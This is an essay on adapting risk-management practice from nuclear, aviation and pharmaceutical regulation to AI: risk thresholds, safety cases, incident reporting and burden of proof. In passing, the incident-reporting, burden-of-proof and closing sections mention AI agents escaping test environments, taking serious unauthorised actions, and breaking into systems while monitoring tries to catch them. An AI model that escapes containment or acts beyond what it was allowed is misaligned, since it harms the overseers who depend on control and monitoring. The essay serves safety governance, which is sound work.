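Several groups want AI regulators to learn from older industries. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations looks for shared features of risk management in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend adapting other industries' risk assessment methods, setting safety margins wide enough to allow for uncertainty, and making comparisons with "appropriate base cases" to show whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial.

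Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may span a broad range. If the estimates for a model run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year, and the limit is 1 in 10,000, its risk could be anywhere from a tenth of the limit to a hundred times the limit. A regulator that applies a wide safety margin would reject the model until the developer has better evidence. This policy is defensible when a catastrophe is possible, but it could also keep a harmless and useful model off the market.

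Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have mostly set their risk limits by copying other industries. They suggest that AI regulators may need cost-benefit analysis instead. For now, they want companies to define acceptable levels of risk and use them to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. Companies would then base most release decisions on tests of those capabilities, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

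A limit on individual risk can permit far more harm when it is carried over to an activity that exposes more people. If a chemical plant exposed each of its 50,000 neighbours to HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk of death, one in a million a year, the expected toll would be one death every 20 years. An AI model that exposed all eight billion people in the world to the same risk would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. Anyone who borrows a limit on individual risk therefore also needs a limit on total expected deaths.

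A company may have good reasons to depart from older industries' norms, but it should explain them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on Campos and colleagues' *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal that draws on aviation and nuclear practice. Almost every company scored 0% on justifying departures from industry norms, and none defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

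Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These figures depend on a standard that the assessors' organisation, SaferAI, helped to create, and they measure what companies have written down rather than what they do. The zeros for justification are harder to dismiss, because a company could have scored points there just by explaining why it didn't follow aviation.

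### The case against

Ziosi and colleagues argue that frontier AI brings new kinds of challenges and changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. Most AI risk standards date from when systems had narrow purposes. Their paper still aims to bring AI practice closer to established risk management, so it is stronger evidence against copying older industries' rules unchanged than against borrowing from those industries at all.

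At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the question with AI developers and researchers. According to an OECD blog post on the discussion, one objection to similar limits for AI was that the systems are new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents. Another was that they have too many uses for anyone to estimate the risks well. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits.

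Regulators don't have to wait for a disaster before setting limits, as the history of nuclear power shows, but they may not be able to make an AI limit as precise as a nuclear one. Reactor engineers could estimate the chance of a severe accident before one happened by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and generators, many of which other industries had used for years. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates from which anyone could calculate the chance that it will hack a company.

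OpenAI says rigorous safety cases are hard to make because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is plausible, since an argument that covers everything today's model can do may not cover the next one. But in aviation, when a manufacturer can't make a rigorous case that an aircraft is safe, the usual response is to delay it or restrict its use. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In November 2026 it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of development.

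### Which practices transfer?

Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that companies can take governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance, such as audits and clear responsibility for decisions, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

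Incident reporting transfers well because it doesn't depend on already knowing the risk. Arnold and Llerena want investigators to find out how hard the test environment was to escape from, how quickly the company noticed, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. An aviation investigator would ask similar questions about a crash. If developers also reported the number of tasks their models attempted, regulators could start building a baseline. They wouldn't need a theory of how AI models work, but they would need consistent definitions and a way to check for missing reports.

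Fixed comparators may work better for AI than for medical devices. A manufacturer may no longer make the original infusion pump, but an AI company can keep an old model and run this year's tests on both it and the new one. Comparing every release with the same stored model would expose a decline that builds up in small steps. These comparisons wouldn't capture changes in how customers use the models, so the company would also need incident reports.

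Requiring the developer to prove safety matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose a new model has completed 500,000 test tasks without a serious unauthorised action, and the limit is 2 such actions per million tasks. The true rate could still be as high as 6 per million. The developer could release the model if the regulator had to prove it too dangerous, but a developer that has to prove the model safe enough must first run another million tasks without a serious unauthorised action, or find other evidence.

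This proof usually takes the form of a safety case. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. A company might argue that its AI agent can't break into well-protected systems, that the company's monitoring would catch an attempt in time, or that the agent is unlikely to try. It would have to support each claim with tests and explain what would prove that claim wrong.

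AI developers shouldn't judge the safety of their own releases. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out that food and drug manufacturers can't be the sole judges of whether their products are safe. They want governments, researchers and civil society to help decide how much risk is too much. An independent assessor could also ask for evidence a company would prefer to leave out, such as the test runs in which its agents escaped.
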